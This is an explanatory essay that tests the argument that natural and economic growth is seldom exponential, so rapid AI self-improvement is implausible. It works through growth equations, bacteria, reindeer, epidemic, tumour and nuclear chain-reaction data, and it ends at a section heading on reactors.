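# Whether exponential growth occurs in nature and in GDP, and what that implies for rapid AI self-improvement

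## The argument, and the kinds of growth it turns on

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Money earning compound interest at a fixed rate grows this way, and bacteria with plenty of food do so for a while. Economists commonly describe the output of rich countries as growing exponentially too. Exponential growth also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and a process that builds on its own results can, under some conditions, grow exponentially or faster.

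Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for that loop, in which AI systems help design more capable successors, which contribute more in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from humans doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Today the phrase means a rapid increase in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to build, so his statement contains no growth law.

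### The argument

One sceptical reply starts from how other things grow. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Growth in nature is seldom exponential.
2. The standard example of exponential growth that has lasted, gross domestic product (GDP), is a shifting and ill-defined measure.
3. Rapid AI self-improvement would need exponential growth, or something faster.
4. So rapid AI self-improvement is implausible.

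GDP is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. Anyone who thinks exponential growth never lasts has to address GDP as a possible counterexample. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, plots real GDP per person in the United States since 1830 and finds a nearly constant long-run growth rate, which means it has grown almost exponentially for nearly two centuries. According to *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016), mainstream macroeconomics treats continuous exponential growth as the normal path and recessions as departures from it.

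The argument in this form appears to be a composite. People have argued for each half, but no author seems to have joined them.

The nearest is the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012) responds to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast runaway technological change by the middle of this century. Modis holds that every natural process that looks exponential follows an S-curve, which starts almost exponentially, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. He fits both kinds of curve to real US GDP, gets a much smaller error for the S-curve (a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250), and concludes that American growth would slow progressively from 2013. The S-curve has one more adjustable constant than an exponential, which accounts for some of its better fit. Modis treats the GDP figures as valid, so a critic who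 thinks GDP is too ill-defined to count as an exponential can't also use his S-curve, which is fitted to the same figures.

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil makes a similar argument in his book *Growth*. According to VoxEU's review, *Growth and civilisation*, he regards all natural growth on Earth as limited and the Singularity as nonsense. His point about GDP, that economic activity depends on energy, is also about limits rather than definitions.

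The economist Diane Coyle is the obvious source for the charge that GDP is ill-defined. A 3:AM Magazine review of her book on GDP quotes her as writing that there is "no such entity as GDP out there in the real world". In a newspaper column excerpted in the Bennett School's *Conventional measures pose the wrong productivity question* (2018), she calls the definition of economic output a matter of convention. The conventions also change. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*, she mentions a major revision of the international rules approved in 2025, although she found the changes disappointingly small. In these sources she criticizes economic statistics, not forecasts about AI.

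Writers who do connect the defects of GDP with AI conclude instead that GDP is a poor guide to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, rejects GDP as a yardstick in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, but he doesn't conclude that a rapid takeoff is unlikely. The economist Philip Trammell expects that once self-replicating, general-purpose robots exist, prosperity could explode without GDP exploding, or GDP could explode without prosperity doing so.

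### One equation for most kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow with a single equation in hand, which economists use and which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the quantity that grows, and dA/dt is its rate of change over time. The constant k scales that rate. The returns exponent, r, determines how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the rate of change by 2^r.

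Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r−1), and the kind of growth depends on how that rate changes as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. If r is below 1, the rate falls and growth is sub-exponential. When r is 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. When r is between 0 and 1, A grows like a power of t with an exponent greater than 1. For example, r = 0.5 gives growth like t², and r = 0.999 gives growth like t^1000, which is still sub-exponential. When r is negative, growth is slower than linear.

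If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises without limit, which makes the growth super-exponential. In this equation the growth is also hyperbolic, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists took the word from them. The equation can be useful even if no real quantity becomes infinite, because it can fit a process well for a while before some limit makes it fail.

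Two kinds of growth need a change to the equation. Logistic growth, the simplest S-curve, subtracts a term from the exponential:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the subtracted term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The usual example of what the subtracted term represents is overcrowding in a population. Modis calculates that the matching exponential is 15% above the S-curve when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, and twice as high when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling.

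The other change is to let the feedback be a little stronger than proportional, but by less than any extra power of A:

dA/dt = kA × log A

Here the percentage growth rate is k × log A, which rises slowly as A grows, but without limit. Log A grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential, which is called double-exponential growth. It overtakes every exponential, but A stays finite at every date because log A does. Ord thinks such a law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number. He uses "singular growth" for all growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, because hyperbolic growth is only one kind.

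Critics of the Singularity have not always kept these kinds of growth apart, and an objection to one may not apply to another. The physicist Christopher Baird defines the Singularity as technology becoming essentially infinite, but his illustration in *When will the technological singularity occur?* (2013) is a power that doubles every two years, which never becomes infinite. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that exponential growth is unsustainable, but his example is a process that doubles in fourteen years and then again in seven, which isn't exponential. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, which makes the growth singular.

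### Rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity growing exponentially at rate k per year doubles every 0.69/k years, or roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage when the percentage is small. A savings account at 1% doubles in about 70 years. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Edward Felten put the growth of computing power at about 60% a year for several decades, which doubled it every 18 months and improved it roughly ten-billion-fold. Felten argued that exponential growth doesn't by itself amount to an explosion, since a savings account also grows exponentially.

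On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore appears as a straight line with slope k. The line bends downward if growth is sub-exponential and upward if it is super-exponential. The straight line also shows that exponential growth has no "knee" where it suddenly takes off. As Modis points out, where the curve seems to turn upward on an ordinary graph depends on how the vertical axis is drawn.

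### A worked example

Suppose four quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year (k = 0.1, compounding continuously). They differ only in r.

| Year | r = 0 (linear) | r = 0.5 (power of time) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
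| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

After one year, the highest and lowest values differ by less than 1%. Even after five years, a modest measurement error would make it hard to tell neighbouring columns apart. By year 19, the linear quantity is growing at 3.4% a year and the hyperbolic one at 200%.

The three quantities differ in how long they take to double. The exponential one doubles every 6.9 years. The linear one takes 10 years to double the first time, then 20, then 40. The hyperbolic one takes 5.9 years, then 4.1, then 2.9, then 2.1. Each of its doublings takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 20 years.

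With a ceiling of 100, the exponential becomes an S-curve that reaches 6.3 in year 19, compared with 6.7 without the ceiling, so it would be hard to tell from nineteen years of data that a ceiling exists. Around year 46, the S-curve reaches 50 and the plain exponential reaches 99.

The double exponential is perhaps the most surprising, because it is larger than the hyperbolic quantity for most of the 20 years before the hyperbolic quantity becomes infinite. If its units are chosen so that it also starts out growing at 10% a year, it has grown 156-fold by year 18, when the hyperbolic quantity has grown 100-fold. The hyperbolic quantity overtakes it within the next year and becomes infinite at year 20. The double exponential stays finite and reaches about 190 million times its starting value by year 30.

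The example also exposes a gap in premise 3, the claim that rapid self-improvement needs exponential growth or better, because growth can be fast without being exponential. A linear process with k = 1 would reach 20 in year 19, three times as high as the exponential in the table. In the case of AI, Ord points out that if automation only made research run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. The shape does determine whether the percentage growth rate falls, holds steady or rises, and an explosion in Good's sense seems to need a steady or rising rate, at least for a time.

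Good thought an intelligence explosion was unquestionable. In the Princeton CITP post, Felten replied that an explosion depends on returns. Chess programs' ratings had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, so that the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linear. He found this very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. This slow growth is possible, but the chess record is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because chess ratings are already logarithms, as Ord notes. The same record counts as exponential if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

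### Three readings of "seldom exponential"

The claim about nature has at least three possible meanings: exponential growth never occurs there, never lasts, or is never exact.

The boldest claim is that exponential growth never occurs. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a Stanford student project, asserts that exponential growth "lacks grounding in any scientific or natural sense" and cites Modis in support. Modis writes "There are No Exponentials" in a heading, but his evidence doesn't go that far. He writes that all S-curves behave like exponentials early on, and he reports that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production about as well as an S-curve does for the 92 years from 1859 to 1951. Magnus Vinding, who is sceptical about continued rapid growth, begins *The future of growth* (2017) by calling exponential growth a common pattern throughout nature, then adds that it tends not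 to last.

Most critics mean the "never lasts" version. Christoph Hartmann, a computational neuroscientist by training, argues in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (2023) that nothing grows exponentially indefinitely. Bacteria do so until they reach the side of the dish, and AI will run into limits of computing power, algorithms, data and experiment. He also recognizes that the argument doesn't establish when the limit will arrive. If it arrives only after AI has used up the resources of the universe, that is "a bit too late for us". The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he calls the slogan that all exponentials become S-curves technically true but no guide to when. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will flatten, but expects it to happen after the Singularity.

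So the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. Modis, unusually, gives a figure. From oil, transistors and population, he estimates that the final level is at most about 14 times the level at which an exponential begins to affect society seriously, which he thinks is too little to be alarming. But he admits that placing this point is subjective, and he assumes that a process below a tenth of its final size can't affect society seriously. The early part of a curve also doesn't determine its ceiling. Modis's fit to world population from 1900 to 2009 is an S-curve that is already flattening, but his fit to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which he says could be off by up to 75% either way.

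The "never exact" objection rests on the mathematical fact that exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, meaning that the result fails unless a parameter takes one precise value. Horii observes that almost all models in which an economy generates its own long-run growth contain such a condition, and that direct evidence about how knowledge spreads doesn't support it. The objection is weaker for living populations. If each cell divides at a rate that doesn't depend on how many others there are, twice as many cells make twice as many new cells, so r = 1.

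If r is slightly below or above 1, growth stays close to exponential for a long time. In year 19, the quantity in the worked example would be 6.6 with r = 0.99 and 6.8 with r = 1.01, compared with 6.7 under truly exponential growth. With r = 1.01, however, it would become infinite in year 1,000.

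## Growth in living populations, epidemics and tumours

Living populations can grow exponentially because reproduction adds to a population in proportion to its size. As long as birth and death rates per head stay constant, the returns exponent is exactly 1. The English economist Thomas Malthus built his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) on this fact. He argued that an unchecked population would double about every 25 years, as he thought the population of the United States had, while food production could at best grow linearly. He concluded that no population could grow exponentially for long, because hunger, disease or fewer births would limit it to what the food supply could support.

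In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst modelled the limits on population growth with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate per head falls in a straight line as the population rises. Growth stops at a ceiling that ecologists call the carrying capacity, and a population above it shrinks, as Ganter notes in *Lecture 11 Intraspecific Population Regulation*. The straight line was the simplest assumption, and real populations need not follow it.

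### Bacteria in a flask

Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes cannot keep doing so for even two days. In that time, one cell would go through 144 doublings and become 2^144 cells, or about 2 × 10^43. At a trillionth of a gram each, the cells would outweigh the Earth after 44 hours and weigh about 3,700 times as much as the Earth by the end of the second day.

Real cultures grow in phases, and Fink and Manhart (2026) use a simple model with three of them in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. In the lag phase, the cells adjust to their new medium and hardly multiply. In the exponential phase, they divide at a constant rate. This phase is about as close to true exponential growth as biology gets. In the stationary phase, the cells have used up the limiting nutrient and growth stops.

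The phase is short, but it can recur. Fink and Manhart note that microbes in laboratories, and in some natural environments, grow in cycles that begin with each new pulse of nutrients. The best-known example is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, through between six and seven doublings, and then stops. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations, or about 11,000 rounds of growth, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the team to freeze them. Exponential growth ended within a day in any one flask, and the line of descent kept doubling for three decades only because the researchers discarded 99% of the cells every day and gave the rest fresh nutrients.

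### Wild populations

Animals in the wild don't have an experimenter to renew their food, so crowding should show up in their growth rates. Sibly and colleagues (2005), in *On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects*, looked for it in a database of population counts. They used a more flexible version of Verhulst's equation:

growth rate per head = k × (1 − (N/K)^θ)

K is the carrying capacity and k is the maximum growth rate. The new constant, θ, determines how early crowding begins to slow growth. If θ is 1, the equation is Verhulst's. At a tenth of its carrying capacity, a population grows at 99% of its maximum rate if θ is 2, 90% if θ is 1, and only 68% if θ is 0.5. A population with a high θ therefore grows almost exponentially until it nears its carrying capacity, while one with a low θ hardly has an exponential phase.

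Sibly and colleagues found that θ was below 1 in 78% of the 1,780 series for which they could estimate it, with little difference between mammals, birds, fish and insects. Biologists had expected large, long-lived animals to have a high θ and insects a low one. In 613 series, θ differed from 1 by more than chance would explain, and in 581 of those it was lower. If these estimates are right, most of these populations began to slow long before they approached their limits. The growth rate increased with density in only about 1% of the series.

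Other ecologists disputed the estimates. A reply, *Comment on "On the regulation of populations of mammals, birds, fish, and insects"*, argued that the study had confused two types of model, that its estimates appeared biased, and that it had neglected migration and the effects of predators and prey. *Non-linear density dependence in time series is not evidence of non-logistic growth* (2008) pointed out that an ordinary logistic population can appear to have a low θ if the interval between counts doesn't match the time crowding takes to act. Clark, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *The theta‐logistic is unreliable for modelling most census data*, rejected the flexible equation for most data of this kind. These objections make the value of θ doubtful, but they give little reason to think that crowding has no effect.

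Before fitting the model, the team removed populations in significant decline and the few whose growth rate rose with density. A population growing at a constant rate would probably have been excluded too, because θ is impossible to estimate when growth doesn't respond to density. So the study provides evidence about how populations slow down, but not about what share of them grow exponentially.

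A reindeer herd on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea seems to have grown exponentially. Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, reported that 29 reindeer were brought there in 1944, and that the herd reached an estimated 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in the summer of 1963. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, calculate that it grew by an average of 34% a year up to 1957 and 28% a year after that. Growth may not have been slowing throughout, because the first herd had 24 young females and only five males and so could have grown exceptionally fast for two years. Steady growth of 28% a year from then on would match both later counts and amount to six doublings in the remaining 17 years. But with only three counts, we can only guess how the herd grew in the years between them.

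When Klein returned in 1966, he found 42 reindeer. He thought nearly all the others had died in the winter of 1963–64, and he attributed the crash to food supply combined with climate. In the Geophysical Institute's *When reindeer paradise turned purgatory*, he recalls that in 1963 the animals were "really hammering the lichens" and had become smaller. Miller and colleagues blame the weather alone. They show that an apparent fall in calves per 100 cows, from 75 to 60, came from using the wrong sample for 1957, and that the figure was about 60 in both years. They also argue that a food shortage would have caused a decline over several years. On St Paul Island, about 400 kilometres away, a herd grew by 18% a year for 27 years, then dwindled over the next twelve.

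Miller and colleagues accept that a shortage of food would eventually have stopped the herd's growth on St Matthew. But a hard winter killed 99% of the herd first, while it was still growing at close to its maximum rate. The herd never levelled off, so it doesn't fit Modis's claim that natural growth follows S-curves.

### Epidemics

An epidemic behaves somewhat like a population of infections. If every infected person infects two others, cases double with each generation of the disease, meaning the time between one infection and the infections it causes. Standard epidemic models assume that growth is exponential at first, when almost everyone can still catch the disease and anyone may meet anyone else. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2016), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease outbreaks*, tested this by letting the exponent vary:

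dC/dt = k × C^p

C is the total number of cases so far, and dC/dt is the rate of new cases. The exponent p is the same as the returns exponent. For p between 0 and 1, *Is it growing exponentially fast?* gives the exact solution, in which total cases eventually grow in proportion to time to the power 1/(1 − p).

Small changes in p have large effects. If an outbreak starts with one case and k is 0.3 per day, after 40 days there would be about 163,000 cases with p = 1, about 2,700 with p = 0.9, and 86 with p = 0.61.

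The last of those values is the average that Viboud and colleagues found when they fitted the equation to the first three to five generations of about twenty outbreaks. The 1918 influenza in San Francisco grew very nearly exponentially (p = 0.98), as did a 1972 smallpox outbreak in Khulna, Bangladesh (0.95). For measles in London in 1948, p was only 0.5. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–15, p ranged from 0.14 in one Liberian district to 0.97 in others, which suggests that it depends on the place as much as on the virus.

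Many of the estimates are rough. For Gueckedou in Guinea, where the Ebola epidemic probably began, the best estimate of p was 0.71, but anything from 0.31 to 1 was plausible. The researchers also chose outbreaks with convenient data, and they didn't allow p to exceed 1, so random errors around a true value of 1 could only lower the average. Such errors can't fully explain why the average was below 1, because in Montserrado, which contains the Liberian capital, even the upper end of the range was 0.77.

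An epidemic can grow more slowly than an exponential even when plenty of people are left to infect. One reason is that contacts are local. If people infect only their neighbours, most new infections happen at the edge of the infected area, since people in the middle are surrounded by others who have already had the disease. The length of the edge grows in proportion to the radius, and the area in proportion to its square. New cases are therefore proportional to the square root of total cases, which means p = 0.5. Viboud and colleagues cite clustered contacts of this kind for diseases such as Ebola and HIV, which need close contact to spread, whereas influenza travels through the air and is less tied to a fixed circle of contacts. They also cite changes in behaviour and control measures as reasons for slower growth.

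Adding local outbreaks together can hide sub-exponential growth. The early spread of Ebola in West Africa looked exponential overall, partly because the virus kept reaching new districts. In earlier work, the same team had found that each district's outbreak grew sub-exponentially for at least three generations of the disease.

Changed behaviour seems to have mattered more in China at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, Maier and Brockmann (2020) found that confirmed cases in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, grew exponentially in early January 2020. From 24 January to 9 February, they grew only in proportion to t^2.3. In the other badly affected provinces, cases grew in proportion to t^(2.1 ± 0.3) from the first day of reporting. The exponents 2.3 and 2.1 both correspond to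 a p between 0.5 and 0.6 in the equation above.

Their explanation is that healthy people withdrew from circulation at a steady rate, through curfews or their own caution, so the virus ran out of people to infect even though most of the population had never had it. Fewer contacts alone would have lowered the growth rate, but growth would have stayed exponential as long as each case still infected more than one other person. Their model reproduced both the short exponential phase in Hubei and the immediate power law elsewhere. Its predictions for the final number of laboratory-confirmed cases were 4% too low for Hubei and 7% too low for the rest of mainland China. Maier and Brockmann don't rule out other causes, because the data cover only a few weeks.

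Other papers describe the same weeks differently. *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset for non-pharmaceutical intervention and containment of the COVID-19 pandemic* finds that new cases in nearly all provinces grew exponentially, at a rate of about 0.3 a day, in the first week after the lockdown of Wuhan, Hubei's capital. Most of that growth came from people who had caught the virus in Hubei. *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* finds that outside Hubei the daily growth rate of total cases was already falling by about 15% a day from 25 January. A week of counts is too little to distinguish a brief exponential phase from the steep beginning of a power law, but any exponential phase outside Hubei was very short.

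### Tumours

A tumour may at first grow exponentially, like bacteria with unlimited food, because its cells divide without the usual restraints, but its growth has usually slowed by the time anyone can measure it. *Differences in predictions of ODE models of tumor growth* describes exponential growth as a good model of the early stages that fails once the tumour depends on new blood vessels and begins to run short of nutrients.

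Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, compared nine models on two sets of mice. Twenty received a million mouse lung-cancer cells under the skin, and 34 received a million human breast-cancer cells. The researchers then measured the tumours with calipers for up to 22 and 38 days respectively. Three of the models matter most here:

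- Exponential: dV/dt = aV, where V is the tumour's volume.
- Power law: dV/dt = aV^γ, where γ is again the returns exponent.
- Gompertz: dV/dt = a × e^(−βt) × V, in which the percentage growth rate itself decays exponentially. The name comes from Benjamin Gompertz, who devised the formula to describe human mortality.

An exponential curve starting from the volume of the injected cells fitted both the lung and the breast tumours worse than any of the other eight models. Its typical error was about three times that of the Gompertz curve for the lung tumours and more than four times for the breast tumours. The exponential fitted much better when the researchers let the starting volume vary, but the fitted starting volumes were about 13 cubic millimetres for the lung tumours and 68 for the breast tumours, whereas the injected cells took up about one. The tumours must therefore have grown faster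 before the measurements began than during them.

The Gompertz curve and the power law both fitted well. The typical value of γ was 0.79 for the lung tumours and 0.58 for the breast tumours. A model that starts exponentially and then turns linear fitted the breast tumours slightly better still, and all of those tumours were already in the linear phase when measurements began.

Geometry may also partly explain this growth. If only cells in a thin outer layer divide, growth is proportional to the tumour's surface area, which increases as volume to the power 2/3. An exponent of 1 would mean that dividing cells are spread evenly through the tumour. The exponents for the lung tumours fall between 2/3 and 1, and those for the breast tumours are a little below 2/3.

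The data don't show whether these tumours had a ceiling. A Gompertz curve always has one, and the typical fitted values for the lung tumours put it at about 12 cubic centimetres. A tumour that size would weigh roughly half as much as a mouse and have eight times the volume of the largest lung tumour in the experiment. The power law has no ceiling, and it fitted the lung tumours equally well. The plain logistic curve had the second-worst fit in both groups, worse than the exponential with an adjustable starting volume. These data therefore give little support to the logistic, the simplest S-curve, although the Gompertz curve is also S-shaped.

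Evidence from patients also suggests that tumour growth slows. *Classical mathematical models for prediction of response to chemotherapy and immunotherapy* compared six models on data from 1,472 patients and found that the Gompertz curve gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. But those patients were receiving treatment, so their tumours weren't growing naturally. Recent work still uses exponential models in some cases. *A stochastic modelling framework for cancer patient trajectories* (2025) recommends one for small tumours over limited periods, and *Practical Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Models in Oncology* (2025) reports the use of one for leukaemia in mice. Exponential growth may fit leukaemia because its cells circulate in the blood and don't have to grow outward from a solid lump.

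The exponents from Viboud and colleagues and from Benzekry and colleagues can be compared on one scale with the equivalent for Maier and Brockmann's power law in Hubei.

| What grew | Returns exponent | Eventually grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola cases, Bomi district, Liberia, 2014 | 0.14 | t^1.2 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 0.40 | t^1.7 |
| Measles cases, London, 1948 | 0.50 | t^2 |
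| COVID-19 cases, Hubei, 24 January to 9 February 2020 | 0.57 | t^2.3 |
| Breast tumours in mice | 0.58 | t^2.4 |
| Lung tumours in mice | 0.79 | t^4.7 |
| Plague cases, Bombay, 1905 | 0.85 | t^6.7 |
| Smallpox cases, Khulna, 1972 | 0.95 | t^20 |
| Influenza cases, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 | t^50 |

### Fitness in Lenski's bacteria

The quantities so far have all been amounts of something, such as cells, animals or cases. Lenski's experiment also measures improvement. The researchers put an evolved strain in a flask with its ancestor and let the two compete. Fink and Manhart explain that fitness in this experiment is the number of times the evolved strain doubles divided by the number of times the ancestor doubles. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved strain doubles three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

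*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli* describes a test, over 50,000 generations, of whether organisms in a constant environment eventually run out of ways to improve, as biologists often assume. The test compared two curves that both slow down over time. One levels off at a maximum (biologists call it hyperbolic, though elsewhere that term often describes growth that runs to infinity). The other has no maximum. It is a power law, in which the logarithm of fitness rises in proportion to the logarithm of time. The power law fitted much better. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, it also accurately predicted later fitness from the early part of the record alone.

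Growth under this kind of power law still slows severely. Going from generation 5,000 to 50,000 gives the same percentage gain as going from 500 to 5,000, but takes ten times as long. Even the absolute gain per generation shrinks, so growth is slower than linear and the returns exponent is negative. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons for the slowdown. Beneficial mutations help less when a bacterium is already fit. Lineages with different beneficial mutations also compete, so some of those mutations are lost.

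Fitness in this sense is relative, because it measures success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a fitter strain doesn't necessarily grow faster than its ancestor when each is grown in a separate flask, and that the evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells. Other measures of the same bacteria might have followed a different curve.

### Which reading of premise 1 survives

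Bacteria with fresh food grow exponentially every day in laboratories, so exponential growth does occur in nature. In all these cases, though, it doesn't last unless someone renews the food or the supply of people to infect. It can end without levelling off at a ceiling. The reindeer population crashed, and the bacteria's fitness kept rising ever more slowly, with no sign of a ceiling after 50,000 generations.

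The third reading, that natural growth is never exactly exponential, is too weak for epidemics and tumours. Over a few weeks, growth with an exponent of 0.98 is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, but an exponent of 0.6 produces a visibly different curve. In many of these cases, growth was well below exponential early on, long before the disease had reached most of the population or the tumour had neared any limit on its size. "Seldom exponential" therefore fairly describes the outbreaks and solid tumours that researchers have measured. Those cases weren't chosen at random, so we can't infer from them how often growth is exponential in nature as a whole.

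In the exceptions, the cells or viruses can all multiply without hindering one another, as with bacteria in fresh medium, an airborne virus in a city and perhaps leukaemia cells in the blood. Where growth can happen only at an edge, as in a solid tumour or a disease that passes between neighbours, the exponent falls below 1.

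## Exponential processes in physics and chemistry

Physics supplies a more general reason than unhindered reproduction to expect exponential growth, at least at the start of a process.

### Why so much growth starts out exponential

A pencil balanced exactly on its point would stay there, but the slightest tilt makes it fall, and the tilt grows faster the larger it gets. Physicists call such a balance an unstable equilibrium. In the simplest case, the size of the disturbance, x, determines its own rate of change. If the law connecting the two is smooth, it looks like this near the equilibrium:

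dx/dt = ax + bx² + cx³ + …

There is no constant term, because nothing changes at the equilibrium itself. When x is a thousandth, x² is a millionth, so the first term outweighs the rest unless a is zero. Dropping the smaller terms, which is called linearisation, leaves dx/dt = ax, the equation for exponential growth. If a is positive, the disturbance grows exponentially until it is large enough for the other terms to matter. The equation for a real pencil is slightly more complicated, but the pencil's tilt also soon grows exponentially. For a pencil 15 centimetres long, the tilt doubles about every 0.07 seconds, so it grows from a thousandth of a degree to ten degrees in about a second.

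This greatly weakens the knife-edge objection, at least for small disturbances. The first term of the series always has an exponent of 1, so a returns exponent of exactly 1 is less of a coincidence than it would be if every exponent were equally possible. In Verhulst's equation for a crowded population, for example, the first term gives exponential growth and the second represents crowding.

The linearisation argument holds only if the growth law is smooth at zero. When a solid tumour or a local epidemic grows at its edge, its growth rate is proportional to x^(2/3) or x^(1/2), respectively. These curves are infinitely steep at zero, so they can't be linearised there.

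Every weather forecast starts with an error, E₀, because nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly. According to *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019), the conventional view is that this error grows as E₀e^(λt), where λ is a constant growth rate, until the forecast has lost all information about the real weather. On this view, even much better measurements would extend useful forecasts only modestly. If errors doubled every two days, halving the initial error would add two days, and making it a thousand times smaller would add only about 20.

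Real forecasts have gained less than that. *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022) cites an analysis of six years of forecasts from one weather model. Over that period, the error in the starting conditions nearly halved, but the growth rate nearly doubled because smaller errors grow faster. Errors in small atmospheric motions, such as gusts and thunderstorms, grow faster than errors in larger ones. In the growth equation, a percentage rate that falls as the error gets bigger means a returns exponent below 1. If the rate rises steeply enough as errors shrink, even an infinitesimal error reaches full size in a finite time, and better measurements cannot extend forecasts beyond that time. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* also finds that early growth needn't be exponential and that the doubling time depends on how one measures the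 error. So linearisation makes an exponential start likely, but in a system with many interacting parts that phase may end almost at once.

### Nuclear chain reactions

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. At first there are far more nuclei than neutrons, so twice as many neutrons cause twice as many fissions. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) puts the time between one fission and the next at about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

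A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei. If every fission causes two more, a chain that begins with one fission splits 2.4 × 10^24 nuclei, nearly the whole kilogram, in 80 doublings. At 10 nanoseconds per doubling, that takes 0.8 microseconds.

A more careful calculation gives nearly the same doubling time as the round figure of 10 nanoseconds. Uranium-235 releases 2.6 neutrons per fission on average, and if none were lost, their number would double in about 4 nanoseconds. In a real bomb, many escape through the surface. Robert Serber, the physicist whose lectures introduced the Los Alamos scientists to bomb design in 1943, derived a formula that accounts for these losses. For a bare sphere with twice the critical mass (the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction), the formula gives a doubling time of about 12 nanoseconds, so 80 doublings would still take slightly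 less than a microsecond.

A fission chain reaction releases almost all its energy at the end. Fission of a whole kilogram releases as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. In a rough calculation that Reed adapts from Serber's lectures, the first 66 generations release the equivalent of less than one ton, and another 14 doublings multiply that by about 16,000.

The energy also stops the reaction. It heats the uranium, which expands and becomes less dense, so more neutrons escape before they hit a nucleus. In a core of two critical masses, an expansion of about one centimetre ends the chain. Serber pointed out that only the last few generations release enough energy to cause much expansion, which leaves just enough time for a large explosion. Reed estimates that only about 2% of the Hiroshima bomb's 60-kilogram core, or roughly one kilogram, underwent fission, but the number of fissions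 still grew by a factor of more than 10^24.

A chain reaction easily exceeds Modis's limit of about 14-fold growth after an exponential begins to have serious effects. An energy release equivalent to one ton of TNT is already dangerous, and growing another 14-fold takes less than four doublings, or about 40 nanoseconds.

Nuclear chain reactions have occurred in nature as well as in bombs. In 1972 researchers found the remains of natural reactors at Oklo in Gabon, where fission had sustained itself in uranium deposits about two billion years ago.

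### How a reactor slows the same process down

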